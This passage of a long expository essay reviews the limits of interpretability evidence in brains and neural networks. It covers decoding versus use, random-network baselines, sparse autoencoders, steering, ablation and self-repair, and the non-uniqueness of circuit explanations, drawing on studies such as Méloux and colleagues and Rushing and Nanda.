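Their main example is the primary visual cortex, V1, where neurons that prefer edges at the same angle sit together in narrow columns. Classifiers can decode the tilt of a set of stripes from fMRI of V1, even though each voxel, the smallest volume the scanner measures, is too large to isolate a column. This may work because some voxels happen to contain slightly more columns for one angle than another. V1 does represent orientation, but the classifier might instead be using irregularities in V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the display.

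Decoding accuracy can also be misleading about which region does what. Researchers can decode the direction of motion better from V1 than from V5, even though most V5 neurons encode direction and fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to motion. The same caution applies to Cogitate's comparison of posterior and prefrontal cortex.

In *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) looked for decodable information that the brain could also use. Fifteen people saw 92 pictures of objects in an fMRI scanner while doing an unrelated task. For each small cluster of voxels, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate animate from inanimate objects. The classifier draws a boundary between the two categories, and a picture far from the boundary is a clear case. If the brain uses a similar boundary to categorise objects, people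 should categorise the clear cases faster. The researchers had 50 other people sort the same pictures online and tested whether distance from the boundary predicted their reaction times.

They could decode whether an object was animate at 11,745 locations, throughout the part of the visual system they scanned, but distance predicted reaction times to animate objects at only 6,410. They could distinguish faces from bodies at 10,661 locations, but distance predicted reaction times to faces at only 226. In a second experiment, which covered the whole brain, they found information about animacy in prefrontal cortex, but no evidence that it was in a suitable form for making the decision.

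This is good evidence that information can be decodable without being usable by the brain, but the method can't identify precisely which information is usable. It found no location that predicted reaction times to inanimate objects, though people can categorise a hammer. The brain may read out the information in a way the method doesn't model. A positive result isn't conclusive either, because colourful objects, for example, might both be quicker to recognise and lie further from the boundary. Grootswagers and colleagues say that the critical test would be to intervene on the brain.

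### Reverse inference

Neuroscientists make a reverse inference when they conclude from activity in a brain region that a person was engaged in a particular mental process. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, pointed out that this inference isn't deductively valid but can provide some evidence, and that Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how much.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 experiments involve language, and a region is active in 80 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the rest. The region will be active in 80 language experiments and 360 others. If the region is active, the probability that the experiment involved language is therefore 80/440, or 18 per cent. If the region were active in only 5 per cent of the other experiments, the probability would be 80/125, or 64 per cent. A region that responds reliably to language is therefore not much use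 for reverse inference if it also often responds to other things.

Interpretability researchers make a similar inference when they name a feature, usually a direction in a model's activations, after the inputs that activate it. Suppose a feature responds to 90 per cent of passages about deception and 2 per cent of other passages. In a million passages, of which 1,000 are about deception, it will respond to 900 about deception and 19,980 about other things. The label "deception" then fits only about 4 per cent of the passages that activate the feature.

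Researchers may not notice, because they often read only the passages that activate a feature most strongly. If 300 of the deception passages and 100 of the others exceed some high threshold, the label fits 75 per cent of the passages above that threshold. Checking a sample of weaker activations would reveal the problem.

Even perfect selectivity would not establish a feature's function. A feature that responds only to passages about deception might help the model follow the plot of a spy novel, help it deceive someone, or do nothing.

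### Three controls

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers in natural language processing developed three controls for probes. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 12, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels from the same activations. The network can't have computed the labels, since they are random. The probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two scores is called selectivity:

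selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

If a probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 90 per cent on random labels, it may have got most of its first score by memorising a word list. That is much less likely if it scores only 60 per cent on random labels. But selectivity, the gap between the two scores, doesn't show whether the network uses the information, because the control tests what the probe can do by itself.

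The second control is to run the same probe on an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. The activations of such a network often preserve information about the input, and a probe can learn to decode it. A researcher who wants to attribute a result to training should therefore compare the probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on an untrained one, not just with guessing.

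The third control, amnesic probing, removes the decoded information and checks whether the network's performance suffers. Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced it in 2021. They train a linear probe and take the direction *w* it relies on, scaled to length 1. They then subtract from each activation vector *h* whatever lies along that direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*

In the film-review network, *w* is (0, 1), so this turns (*a*, *b*) into (*a*, 0). In a large network, other directions may still carry the same information, so the researchers train another probe on what is left and remove its direction too. They repeat this until a linear probe does no better than guessing, then run the rest of the network on the altered activations. Removing any directions may impair the network, so they also remove the same number of random directions for comparison.

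According to Hu and colleagues, Elazar's group found that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily track how important the information is to the model's behaviour. *Much Easier Said Than Done*, an early study of image networks, similarly reports that ablating the individual units that probes had picked out as most selective caused only small drops in performance, and sometimes none.

Amnesic probing comes closest to testing whether a network uses the decoded information, but its results are still ambiguous. If performance drops, the cause may be the loss of a correlated property that the removed directions also carried. If performance doesn't change, the network may be using a nonlinear encoding of the information that the procedure missed, or later layers may have compensated for the loss.

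### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels in the salmon that significantly predicted what was in the photographs. They wanted to show what happens when researchers test many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 10,000 voxels and accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of a false positive for each, about ten will pass by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable risk by the number of tests.

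Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has its own dead salmons, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Probing researchers had noticed this by 2018. Méloux and colleagues turned the comparison into a formal test. They apply the same method to a trained network and to many randomised ones, and calculate:

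p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

They first trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations on 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 randomised versions of BERT. Reviews contain words like "terrible", and even a random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with bad reviews.

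BERT's middle layers did pass the test for parts of speech, on 500 sentences, though the effect was much smaller than in the comparison with guessing. Training therefore seems to have given those layers grammatical information beyond what random processing of the words provides, but the test can't show whether BERT uses it.

A third experiment tested whether a probe of Pythia-160m, a small language model, could predict the latitude and longitude of a place from its name. This time, the researchers randomised the transformer's layers but kept the trained token vectors, which already contained some geographical information. The probe did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on this baseline. If the researchers had randomised the token vectors too, they couldn't have told whether the trained layers had added anything to the information already in those vectors.

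A comparison with only twenty random networks is a weak test. The lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer can pass at the usual 5 per cent threshold only by beating all twenty. If the researchers had corrected for testing each of BERT's 12 layers, as the salmon study recommends, no layer could have passed. Finding no significant difference for film reviews is therefore only modest evidence that there wasn't one.

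The baseline can also mislead in both directions. In the film-review network, training might have produced the unused copy of *b*, which would then pass the test. And a random network may carry information that a trained network uses, such as which words are in the sentence, and that information would then fail the test. Méloux and colleagues themselves call eliminating dead salmons a very low bar.

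### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Many researchers now look for features with sparse autoencoders instead of choosing a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary:

activation ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction that may correspond to a meaningful feature, and nearly all the *z*s are zero on any given input. The dictionary may contain tens of thousands of directions, so researchers usually have a language model describe the inputs that activate each one.

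Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the activations of trained and randomised Pythia models. A language model described each feature the autoencoders found, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and randomised networks. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

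This suggests that a feature can score well just by responding to one word. For example, a feature in an untrained network responded to "trainers", and its description mentioned people who train others, although one of its top examples was about running shoes. But when Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature, they found that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in the randomised models mostly responded to one or a few. Autoencoders may therefore find something real in trained models that the usual score doesn't measure.

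Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, they fixed the dictionary at random directions and trained only the rest. The partly random autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on identifying concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72). They did just as well at making targeted changes to what the model represents (0.73 against 0.72). These autoencoders weren't entirely random, since their learnable parts were trained on 500 million tokens. But if a mostly random dictionary does almost as well, the scores can't be good evidence that a trained dictionary contains the model's own features.

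The same researchers also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs they tested accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using features other than the ones they were built from.

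### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first specify which questions the explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. The best explanation *e* is then the one with the lowest average error:

error(*e*) = average over questions of D(network's actual answer, answer predicted by *e*)

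Here D measures how far apart the two answers are. Researchers can estimate this error only from a limited number of questions and inputs, so they should report how uncertain they are about the best explanation, as they would for a drug's effect. They should also test that explanation against explicit alternatives, of which a random network is only the simplest.

If every question about the film-review network concerns the first layer's activations, "the network uses the language of the review" and "the network only carries it" have the same error, and collecting more reviews won't separate them. Adding a question about what happens to the output when the second activation is set to zero will. When explanations remain tied, the result should be a wide range of uncertainty, though many published methods would report just one explanation. The proposal doesn't say which questions to ask, so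 two groups could follow it correctly and prefer different explanations of the same model.

### Probes that decode but don't steer

Steering is another way to test whether a model uses some information. It involves adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Several experiments from 2026 found that steering along a probe's direction often doesn't change the output, although we might expect it to if the probe has found information that the model uses.

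*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that a linear probe identified one type of failure in a medical language model with more than 80 per cent accuracy, but that steering didn't correct the failure. This doesn't show that the model carries the information without using it, because the best direction for detecting a property may be the wrong direction for changing it.

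Suppose a layer has two activations, (*c* + *n*, *n*), where *c* is the concept of interest and *n* is irrelevant variation. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives exactly *c*, so the best probe's direction is (1, −1). But changing the concept affects only the first activation, so the direction from "concept absent" to "concept present" is (1, 0). If later layers respond only to the first activation, a push along the probe's direction is about 71 per cent (1/√2) as effective as an equal push along (1, 0), because part of it changes the second activation instead.

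Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this pattern in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a range of directions. One end of the range was a direction designed to separate two classes of text, and the other was the mean difference, the average activation for one class minus the average for the other. To keep the comparison fair, they chose the strength of each push so that all the pushes disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

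Given a random pair of one true and one false answer, the best probes for truthfulness ranked the true one higher at least 96 per cent of the time. But they steered the models only 21 to 64 per cent as strongly as the mean difference, which was a much worse probe. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference, but some other direction steered better than both. A failure to steer along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, unless the researcher has tried other directions.

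Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether directions generalise from one model to another. They used unrelated text to learn a linear translation between two models' activations, then translated the directions. The probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance performance. The mean difference kept 44 to 93 per cent of its steering effect, usually a smaller share than the corresponding probe kept. Someone who only reads two models' activations may therefore think they represent a concept in the same way, even though the models respond differently to the same intervention. Part of the loss may come from the translation, which fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than unrelated text.

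The layer matters as well as the direction. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compares probing and steering across the layers of speech models. In one test of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, probes for the speaker's sex or gender worked best at layer 9 and steering worked best at layer 23. How well probing worked at a layer was almost uncorrelated with how well steering worked there. For the speaker's age in another model, HuBERT, probing worked best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12, and the correlation was 0.64. Probing can therefore sometimes suggest where to intervene, but not reliably.

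In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a language model along a direction at a single layer had no effect on its behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the steering had worked where the researchers applied it, but that its effect faded within a few layers. When they steered at a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. If they had stopped after the first experiment, they might have concluded that the direction was irrelevant.

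*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests replacing the trained probe with the model's own final weights, which normally convert the last layer's activations into words. Applying these weights to an earlier layer shows whether its information is already in a form they can convert, and this strongly predicted where steering would work. This method should be less useful for information that the middle layers use and then transform, because the final weights may not be able to decode its earlier form.

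## What does it show that removing a component changes behaviour?

If removing a component changes what a system does, the component is causally relevant to that behaviour. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from the component's causal role, which is what it computes. An ablation or a lesion can establish causal relevance without showing what the component computes.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscientists' methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, which was used in early home computers and game consoles. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors, then disabled them one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, while disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Some of the others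 stopped only one game.

The transistors perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and aren't specific to any game, but someone who didn't know how the chip worked might think they had found the Donkey Kong transistor. More precise lesions wouldn't have helped, because these were already perfectly precise. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, but it is very hard to find a behaviour that uses only one aspect of a brain.

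### When removal changes the behaviour

A component whose removal changes a behaviour may perform the computation behind that behaviour. It may instead supply something the computation needs, such as information about the stimulus. Or its sudden loss may disturb other components that could perform the computation without it.

The last of these explains a puzzle about zebra finches. An adult male sings a learned courtship song that hardly varies. A brain area called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing, and it receives excitatory signals from another area, Nif. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) silenced Nif in five birds with a drug. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were badly degraded and resembled the babbling of young birds. Injecting the drug just above Nif, closer to HVC, didn't degrade the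 songs, so the drug injected into Nif probably hadn't leaked into HVC.

This looks like evidence that Nif helps compose the song. But when the researchers destroyed Nif in five birds, their songs were close to normal when they sang again two days later. The birds couldn't have relearned the song in the meantime, because they hadn't been singing.

To find out what happened during those two days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds with the most complete lesions, HVC activity dropped at once, and some of the first songs were degraded. The songs were back to normal by the second day, and HVC activity during singing recovered by the third. A simulated chain of neurons reproduced this pattern. Without input from Nif, many neurons didn't reach their firing threshold, so the chain ran slowly or stopped early. It recovered once the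 neurons adjusted their thresholds. Real songs after a lesion were also slower and more often cut short, as the simulation predicted, though other mechanisms could have the same effects.

Otchy and colleagues would call Nif permissive for adult song, meaning that the song suffers if Nif's activity suddenly stops, even though Nif provides no essential information. An instructive area provides information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Nif may well be instructive in young birds, which need it to learn the song by imitation.

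The same paper reports a similar result in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing motor cortex with a drug disrupted the skill, but rats tested five to ten days after losing motor cortex performed normally. One rat went through both procedures and showed both results. Temporary silencing can therefore make an area look more important than it is. Silencing one patch of cortex also has mixed effects on the surrounding network, according to *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*.

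### When removal changes nothing

If removing a component has no effect, and the removal worked, the component may be irrelevant. It may also have been redundant because another component was already doing the same job, or another component may have compensated after the removal.

Suppose a system has two components, A and B, with outputs *a* and *b*. Each output is normally 1 and becomes 0 when its component is removed. In a redundant pair, the system's output is the larger of *a* and *b*. In a chain, where each component needs the other, the system's output is the product of *a* and *b*.

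| Removed | Redundant pair: larger of *a* and *b* | Chain: *a* × *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Someone who removed one component at a time would conclude that neither member of the redundant pair mattered. The primate brain has a somewhat similar pair, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain. Electrically stimulating either one makes the eyes jump. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, destroying one impairs these eye movements only temporarily, but destroying both impairs them persistently.

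Joint removal soon becomes impractical, since 100 components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. It also can't distinguish redundancy from compensation. If B did nothing until A was lost and then took over, every row of the table would show the same output as if A and B were redundant. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports an example in mice, where silencing two motor areas together had more effect than silencing either alone. Both explanations fit that result.

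The timing of an effect can help identify compensation. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) reports that silencing a parietal area on one side of the brain biased perceptual decisions. The bias soon faded while the area was still silenced, and it was smaller in later sessions. An average over all the sessions might have shown little effect.

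It also helps to record from one component while silencing another. In 2016 Nuo Li and colleagues did this with mice that had to wait before licking left or right. During the wait, neurons in a motor area on both sides of the brain carry activity that predicts the lick. Hu and colleagues describe three hypotheses about how the brain maintains this plan, and they make different predictions:

- If each hemisphere relies on its own uninterrupted activity, a hemisphere that has been silenced should not regain the plan.
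- If the hemispheres depend on each other, silencing one should disrupt the plan in both.
- If they hold redundant copies and can communicate, the intact hemisphere should be able to restore the plan in the other.

After Li's group briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the pattern that predicted the lick. When they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the end of the wait. This supports the idea that the two hemispheres hold redundant copies of the plan. A third area was probably not restoring the plan, since it could have done so even after both hemispheres were silenced.

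In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) recorded from both hemispheres while silencing one, and found that the effect varied from mouse to mouse. In some mice, each hemisphere kept the plan while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left hemisphere erased the plan in the right, but silencing the right hardly affected the left. The better the unsilenced hemisphere kept the plan, the better the mouse recovered. The average drop in accuracy, only from 83.9 to 77.3 per cent, doesn't show this difference between mice.

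The arrangement also depended on the task. These mice felt the stimulus with their right whiskers, which send signals to the left hemisphere. When the researchers trained other mice to use their left whiskers, the right hemisphere drove the left instead. A finding that two areas are redundant may therefore hold only for the task and the animals in the experiment.

### Do people need prefrontal cortex to be conscious?

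People who have lost much of their prefrontal cortex should provide an important test of global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) and most versions of higher-order theory. In 2017 Melanie Boly and colleagues, several of them proponents of integrated information theory (IIT), argued that such people are plainly still conscious. In the best-known case, a patient of the neurologist Richard Brickner lost large parts of both frontal lobes to surgery in 1930. His judgement and self-control suffered, but he could hold a conversation and seemed ordinary to people who met him casually. Damage further back in the cortex, by contrast, can take away a particular kind of experience, such as colour.

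Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau replied the same year that a few null findings don't refute prefrontal theories. Lesions rarely destroy all of prefrontal cortex on both sides, and what remains may be enough for consciousness. The brain also has time to compensate, and an ordinary conversation won't reveal a subtle loss. More careful tests have found such a loss. In 2009 Antoine Del Cul, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues flashed a digit, followed it with a mask, and varied the delay between them. Patients with prefrontal damage needed a longer delay than healthy people to report seeing the digit.

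A proponent of GNWT would say that the patients' workspace was damaged, so igniting it took a stronger signal, while a proponent of IIT would say that prefrontal cortex may only direct attention to the digit or affect how readily people say they saw it. So the patients may still have experiences because of redundancy or compensation, and their small deficit may come from losing something that only supports perception.

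The lesions are fairly strong evidence against the claim that an intact prefrontal cortex is necessary for any experience. They are weaker evidence against GNWT, whose workspace extends well beyond prefrontal cortex. But a proponent who relies on this should say how much of the workspace a person could lose before experience fails, because otherwise no patient could count against the theory.

Sudden silencing would leave less time for compensation. The follow-up to Cogitate will disrupt prefrontal cortex in monkeys and mice. If decoding from other areas then gets worse, prefrontal cortex may have been broadcasting the content to them, or they may have lost a steady input that they were used to, as HVC did in the finches. Recording for days after a permanent lesion would help distinguish these explanations, because the effect of losing a steady input should fade without practice.

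### Double dissociations

Some people with brain damage can't recognise faces but can still recognise objects. This doesn't show that the brain has separate machinery for faces. Faces may be harder to tell apart, in which case any damage to a shared system would affect them first. But in the 1990s psychologists described a patient, C.K., who recognised faces normally and had great trouble with objects. Together, the two kinds of patient form a double dissociation, which a difference in difficulty alone can't explain.

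A double dissociation still doesn't show what either component does. If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the two games are doubly dissociated, yet neither transistor is specialised for a game. A researcher can conclude that the games depend on partly different components. To infer a component's role, they need to guess which operation it performs, then test the guess on tasks that share that operation but differ in other ways. If a transistor helps to add numbers, for example, disabling it should also disrupt addition in a spreadsheet.

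### Self-repair in language models

Language models also compensate for missing parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another often made up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so favours networks with backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual attention heads. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct token. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2.0, and a later component restores 70 per cent of this when the head is removed. The score then falls by only 0.6:

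self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect = −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4

Someone ranking heads by the effect of ablation would place this head below one that adds 0.8 and whose loss no later component makes up for. If they held the later component at its normal output during the ablation, they would see the full drop of 2.0.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of each attention head in Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text, and repeated this across a million tokens. They found self-repair for many heads, especially in later layers. It was usually partial, though sometimes the model did better without the head. It also varied so much from token to token that they doubted it had a single explanation.

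Part of the repair came from a step that doesn't respond to the missing head in particular. Before computing the scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so everything left in it is divided by a smaller number and grows. If *r* is the old divisor over the new one, then for a head with no later layers to compensate for it:

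change in score = (*r* − 1) × old score + *r* × change in direct effect

If the old score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and *r* is 1.02, removing the head changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51, or −0.31. Without rescaling the change would be −0.5, so rescaling has restored more than a third of the loss. If *r* is 1.06, the score rises slightly, even though the head was helpful. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling could account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

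### What to put in the component's place

The size of the rescaling depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in a smaller Pythia model, we can compare replacements on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. *r* was above 1 on 91 per cent of these tokens when the replacement came from unrelated text, on 99 per cent when it was the head's average output, and on all of them when it was zero.

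The replacement value can also change what an ablation tests. Suppose a component's output is 11 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 9 when it is singular, and later layers have adapted to values around 10. Setting the output to 10 removes the information about grammatical number and little else. Setting it to zero also shifts the input to later layers by five times the difference between singular and plural, which may disrupt unrelated computations. This would be analogous to silencing Nif. Replacing the output with its value from a random sentence changes nothing if that sentence's subject has the same grammatical number, and otherwise gives later layers the wrong number rather than none.

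The choice of metric also matters, as Hu and colleagues note of activation patching. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and an ablation cuts the right answer's lead in logits from 5 to 2. The lead falls by 60 per cent, the probability of the right answer falls from 99 to 88 per cent, and accuracy doesn't change. The component looks important by the first metric, slightly useful by the second and irrelevant by the third.

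### Weakening a component by degrees

Self-repair could come from a backup that switches on when a head is removed, or from a counterweight, a component that normally counteracts the head and stops when there is nothing to counteract. Removing the head completely may not distinguish the two explanations. In the table, the head normally adds 2.0 to a total score of 5.0, and the backup switches on only when the head is gone.

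| Head's contribution | Backup adds | Total score | Counterweight adds | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (normal) | 0 | 5.0 | −1.4 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 (halved) | 0 | 4.0 | −0.7 | 4.7 |
| 0 (removed) | 1.4 | 4.4 | 0 | 4.4 |

The total is the same in both cases before and after the head is removed, but not when it is halved.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran a graded experiment of this kind on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons were responsible for more than half of the verdict's strength. The researchers set these neurons to a series of values, which they call doses. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value for a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81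 later components contributed to the verdict, and fitted a line:

contribution = baseline + γ × dose

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the components. It was negative for 52 of those, which makes them counterweights by the researchers' definition. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9 per cent of the component's range. A backup that switched on suddenly would not have produced such lines. The slopes were larger for components whose weights were better aligned with the output of the main neurons, which suggests that the connection exists before any ablation.

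But a backup that came on gradually would also fit a line. To distinguish it from a counterweight, as the table defines the term, one has to check whether the component lowers the score in the normal model. Ahmad and colleagues found that some components did and others had almost no effect, so not all of the components' negative slopes reflect opposition that was already there.

They conclude that self-repair has a single explanation. Their account could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw, because setting a neuron to zero or to its average changes it by a different amount on each prompt. But they mainly tested one task, and chose components whose outputs favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the repair they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text. It seems too early to assume that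 all self-repair works the same way.

### When later loops rebuild what was deleted

A network can also recover from a removal by repeating the computation. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Ouro-2.6B, a language model that passes its activations through the same 48 layers four times. They removed directions that dispose the model to say particular words, which belong to what other researchers call its J-space. When they removed the direction for a concept the prompt depended on, but only in the second loop, the model still gave all 42 answers it had previously got right. From this result alone, a researcher could have concluded that the second loop's version of the concept was irrelevant.

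Two further ablations count against this. When Wang and Reid removed the concept's direction in the second, third and fourth loops, only 71 per cent of the answers survived. When they again ablated only the second loop, but removed the ten directions that best reconstructed its activations, only 6 of the 42 answers survived. Removing the directions of ten random words left at least 87 per cent of answers intact, so the number of directions can't explain the damage. Wang and Reid infer that later loops can rebuild a single deleted direction but not the wider set. The control isn't perfect, because removing ten directions chosen to reconstruct the activations takes away more of the activation than removing ten random ones. A stricter control would remove an equal amount of activation in directions unrelated to the answer.

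Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence of rebuilding. They replaced one concept with another in the middle of the model's reasoning and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38 per cent of trials when they made the replacement in the last three loops, but in only 21 per cent when they made it in the second loop alone and 25 per cent in the fourth alone.

Wang and Reid then ranked the old and new answers at the end of each loop among all the tokens the model might produce. When a replacement in the second loop failed, the new answer typically reached rank 7 by the end of that loop, then fell to 44 by the fourth while the old answer returned to first. When a replacement in the fourth loop failed, the old answer was already first when the loop began, and the new one rose only to rank 11. Neither replacement changed the final answer, but later loops had undone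 the early one, while the late one came after the answer had settled.

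## Can several mechanisms fit everything measured inside one network?

Wang and Reid could tell that Ouro was rebuilding a deleted direction because they kept running new ablations on the same model. Nobody can run every experiment on a language model or list every possible explanation of it. On a network with six hidden neurons, researchers can come close to doing both, so they can check whether several explanations still fit the results equally well.

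Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would determine its parameter values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, extend the idea to explanations. Given a particular behaviour and a test for valid explanations, they call the explanation identifiable if only one candidate passes. By their definition, two explanations conflict if they give different algorithms for the same behaviour, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

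### Every circuit for one small task

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations in two ways.

In a circuit-first search, they listed the network's circuits, ran each one with everything else deleted, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label every neuron in a surviving circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activations. In an algorithm-first search, they wrote down a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that held its intermediate steps.

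They tested the formulas with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. Suppose the formula is "not both, and at least one". With inputs 0 and 1, both parts are true and the output is 1. With inputs 1 and 1, "not both" is false. If that value is carried over from the second run into the first, the formula's output becomes 0. A neuron that holds "not both" should have the same effect when its activation is carried over. The score is:

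interchange accuracy = pairs of inputs on which network and formula still agree / all pairs of inputs

Neither search led to a unique explanation at any step:

| Question | Answer for the XOR network |
|---|---|
| How many circuits compute XOR by themselves? | 85 |
| How many ways are there to label each circuit's neurons? | 536 on average |
| How many of the two formulas tested score perfectly? | Both |
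| In how many arrangements of neurons do they do so? | 159 in total |

A circuit from another XOR network shows how one set of activations can support conflicting labels. It had 24 valid interpretations. Two of its first-layer neurons, P and Q, behaved as follows:

| Inputs equal to 1 | Activation of P | Activation of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | above 0.321 | above 0.693 |
| One | −0.003 to 0.321 | 0.230 to 0.693 |
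| Both | below −0.003 | below 0.230 |

A logic gate's output has only two values, so an interpretation has to split each neuron's range of activations in two. If we split P at −0.003 and Q at 0.693, P means "not both" and Q means "neither". XOR is then true when P is on and Q is off. If we split P at 0.321 and Q at 0.230 instead, the neurons swap roles. Both interpretations fit every activation the network produces in normal use.

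An intervention could distinguish the two interpretations. Suppose one input is 1, and we set P alone to the value it takes when both inputs are 1. If P means "not both", the output should change from 1 to 0. If P means "neither", P was already off, so the output should stay at 1. Some of the ambiguity arises because P and Q each distinguish three cases, while the labels allow only two. The network might therefore also do something that fits neither interpretation.

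The algorithm-first search does use interventions, but it still found ties. In this network, 4 of 56 formulas for XOR scored perfectly, in 12 arrangements. These counts overstate the ambiguity, because the four formulas form two pairs, and the formulas within each pair differ only in how they label true and false. That leaves two algorithms, one of which computes XOR and then checks again that at least one input is 1, which doesn't change the result. The remaining ambiguity is mostly about location, since the step "at least one" fits either of two neurons.

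So the counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, but several explanations do fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues trained many networks on single logic gates. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect arrangement in the algorithm-first search, and none had exactly one interpretation in the circuit-first search. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search and from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search. The circuit-first numbers are underestimates because they had to skip the densest circuits.

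Training one network on more gates at once reduced the number of explanations up to four gates, but adding further gates made no significant difference. A follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also found that wider layers led to many more equivalent circuits, and that methods for making networks sparse were only weakly associated with uniqueness.

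Language models are much wider, but they also do far more than compute four gates, so the toy results don't show how common such ties are in language models. Méloux and colleagues also tested one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers contained 3,209 circuits that each did those layers' part of the task perfectly.

### Maps that fit anything

Matching a formula to single neurons is often too strict, because a network can spread a piece of information over many neurons. Researchers may therefore first transform a layer's activations into new coordinates. They then swap one of these coordinates between runs and transform the result back. The transformation is usually linear, but causal abstraction, the theory behind the method, doesn't require this.

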